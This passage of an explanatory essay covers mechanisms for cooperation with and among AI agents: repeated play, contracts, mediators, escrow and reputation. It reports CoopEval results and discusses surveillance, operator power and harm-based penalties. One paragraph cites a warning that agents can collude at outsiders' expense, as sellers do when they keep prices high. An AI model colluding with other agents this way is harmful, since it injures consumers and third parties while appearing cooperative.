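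Suppose the same players meet repeatedly, each stops cooperating for good after a defection, and another round follows with probability δ. A player earns 2/(1 − δ) on average by cooperating throughout and 3 + δ/(1 − δ) by defecting at once, so cooperating does at least as well if δ is at least 0.5. If someone will never meet the agent again, δ is zero and defecting earns them more.

Contracts change the payoffs directly. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 1.5, both end with 1.5. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does, 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector. The payment removes both motives for defecting in the original game, greed for the gain from exploiting a cooperator and fear of being exploited.

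A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It can announce that it will cooperate if both players delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner has delegated gets 2 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. If the partner has not delegated, delegating gives the same result as defecting, so delegating is never worse than defecting. An escrow service offers buyers and sellers similar protection by holding the payment until the goods arrive.

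Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation among self-interested players if repeated encounters are likely enough to continue and reputation records are detailed enough. Mutual defection can also remain stable, so the proof does not show what players will do. The table gives the models' average results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the results after a simulation in which better-performing models became more common.

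| Arrangement | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, Tewolde suggests that contracts did well because they make incentives explicit, whereas reputation records have to be interpreted. The models seem to have interpreted records badly, since they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

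This ranking may not hold for people. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave more when kindness passed between different partners than when the same two people exchanged it. The models also had no guilt or sense of fairness. They resemble the customers an operator should worry about most, those who care only about money, but most customers care about other things too.

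The games also enforced every contract automatically. If a shop could prove only a quarter of breaches, the payment in the prisoner's dilemma would have to exceed 4 instead of 1. Contracts therefore work best where a platform can easily check whether they were kept, as with a parcel delivery, and are less useful for vague duties like doing a fair share of a team's work.

Escrow or a modest deposit looks like the best place to start for a shop's agents. Either can work with strangers and, unlike a reputation record, requires information about only one transaction. An operator with regular customers may need only the right to stop serving those who cheat.

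### Surveillance and the power to punish

Operators that rely on penalties have a reason to watch people more closely, because a higher chance of detection (q) allows a smaller penalty. Cameras, verified identities and shared records all raise q, but they also collect information about the honest majority. If many companies share a record, one disputed refund could exclude someone from much of the market. Operators should therefore keep records only as long as a dispute requires, and let people see and correct them.

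The owner of the agents would also have a lot of power over the people who deal with them. A company that writes the rules, supplies the evidence and keeps the fines has an interest in finding people guilty. In *CoopEval*, the players proposed contracts and mediators, voted on which to use, and could still reject the winning contract. Customers of a large platform usually have to accept the company's terms or go elsewhere.

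Tewolde warns that agents can also cooperate at other people's expense, as sellers do when they agree to keep prices high. Such agents would score well on cooperation, so a measure of success has to include the effects on people outside the agreement.

People may accept some enforcement by machines, since bots that punished selfish Helpers gained as much trust as humans did. But those bots were defending a person who had received nothing. People may have less trust in an agent that fines customers on behalf of its own employer. An independent body should decide disputed cases, and the operator should face penalties too. For example, a shop that keeps customers' deposits when they make false claims should compensate them when its agent breaks a promise.

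### When nobody is harmed

Cheating a machine may not harm anyone, and many people seem to take this into account. In the experiment described in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, participants chose the less selfish option about 24% of the time when a person received the machine's earnings, but only 9% of the time when nobody did.

These figures describe behaviour and don't establish what people owe. Even so, harm is a better basis for a penalty than hurt pride in the machine, which nobody has shown to exist. The rule F > g/q gives the penalty needed to deter a selfish person, whether or not the act hurts anyone. An alternative is to charge h/q, where h is the harm to other people. The expected penalty for defecting then equals the harm, and there is no penalty if nobody else is harmed.

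Under this rule, a false refund claim would still bring a penalty, because the shop's owner loses money. Repeatedly blocking a delivery robot would too, because someone is waiting for the parcel. Being rude to a shop's agent or declining to do it a favour would not bring a penalty. An operator that wants to penalise someone should be able to say who lost what.

Small harms can be easy to overlook, especially when spread across many people. A customer who wastes an agent's time may make others wait, and repeated losses may raise prices. The operator can measure these effects and should not assume them. People also remain free to judge character for themselves, as Trustors did when they sent less money to Helpers who had been selfish towards bots.

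The same test applies to campaigns for kinder norms. Bonnefon told Dolan that making people aware of changing norms builds trust better than giving bots a human appearance. Such a campaign could help when an agent's work benefits people who would otherwise lose out. But if nobody needs the money a bot would receive, a campaign shouldn't try to stop people from keeping it.
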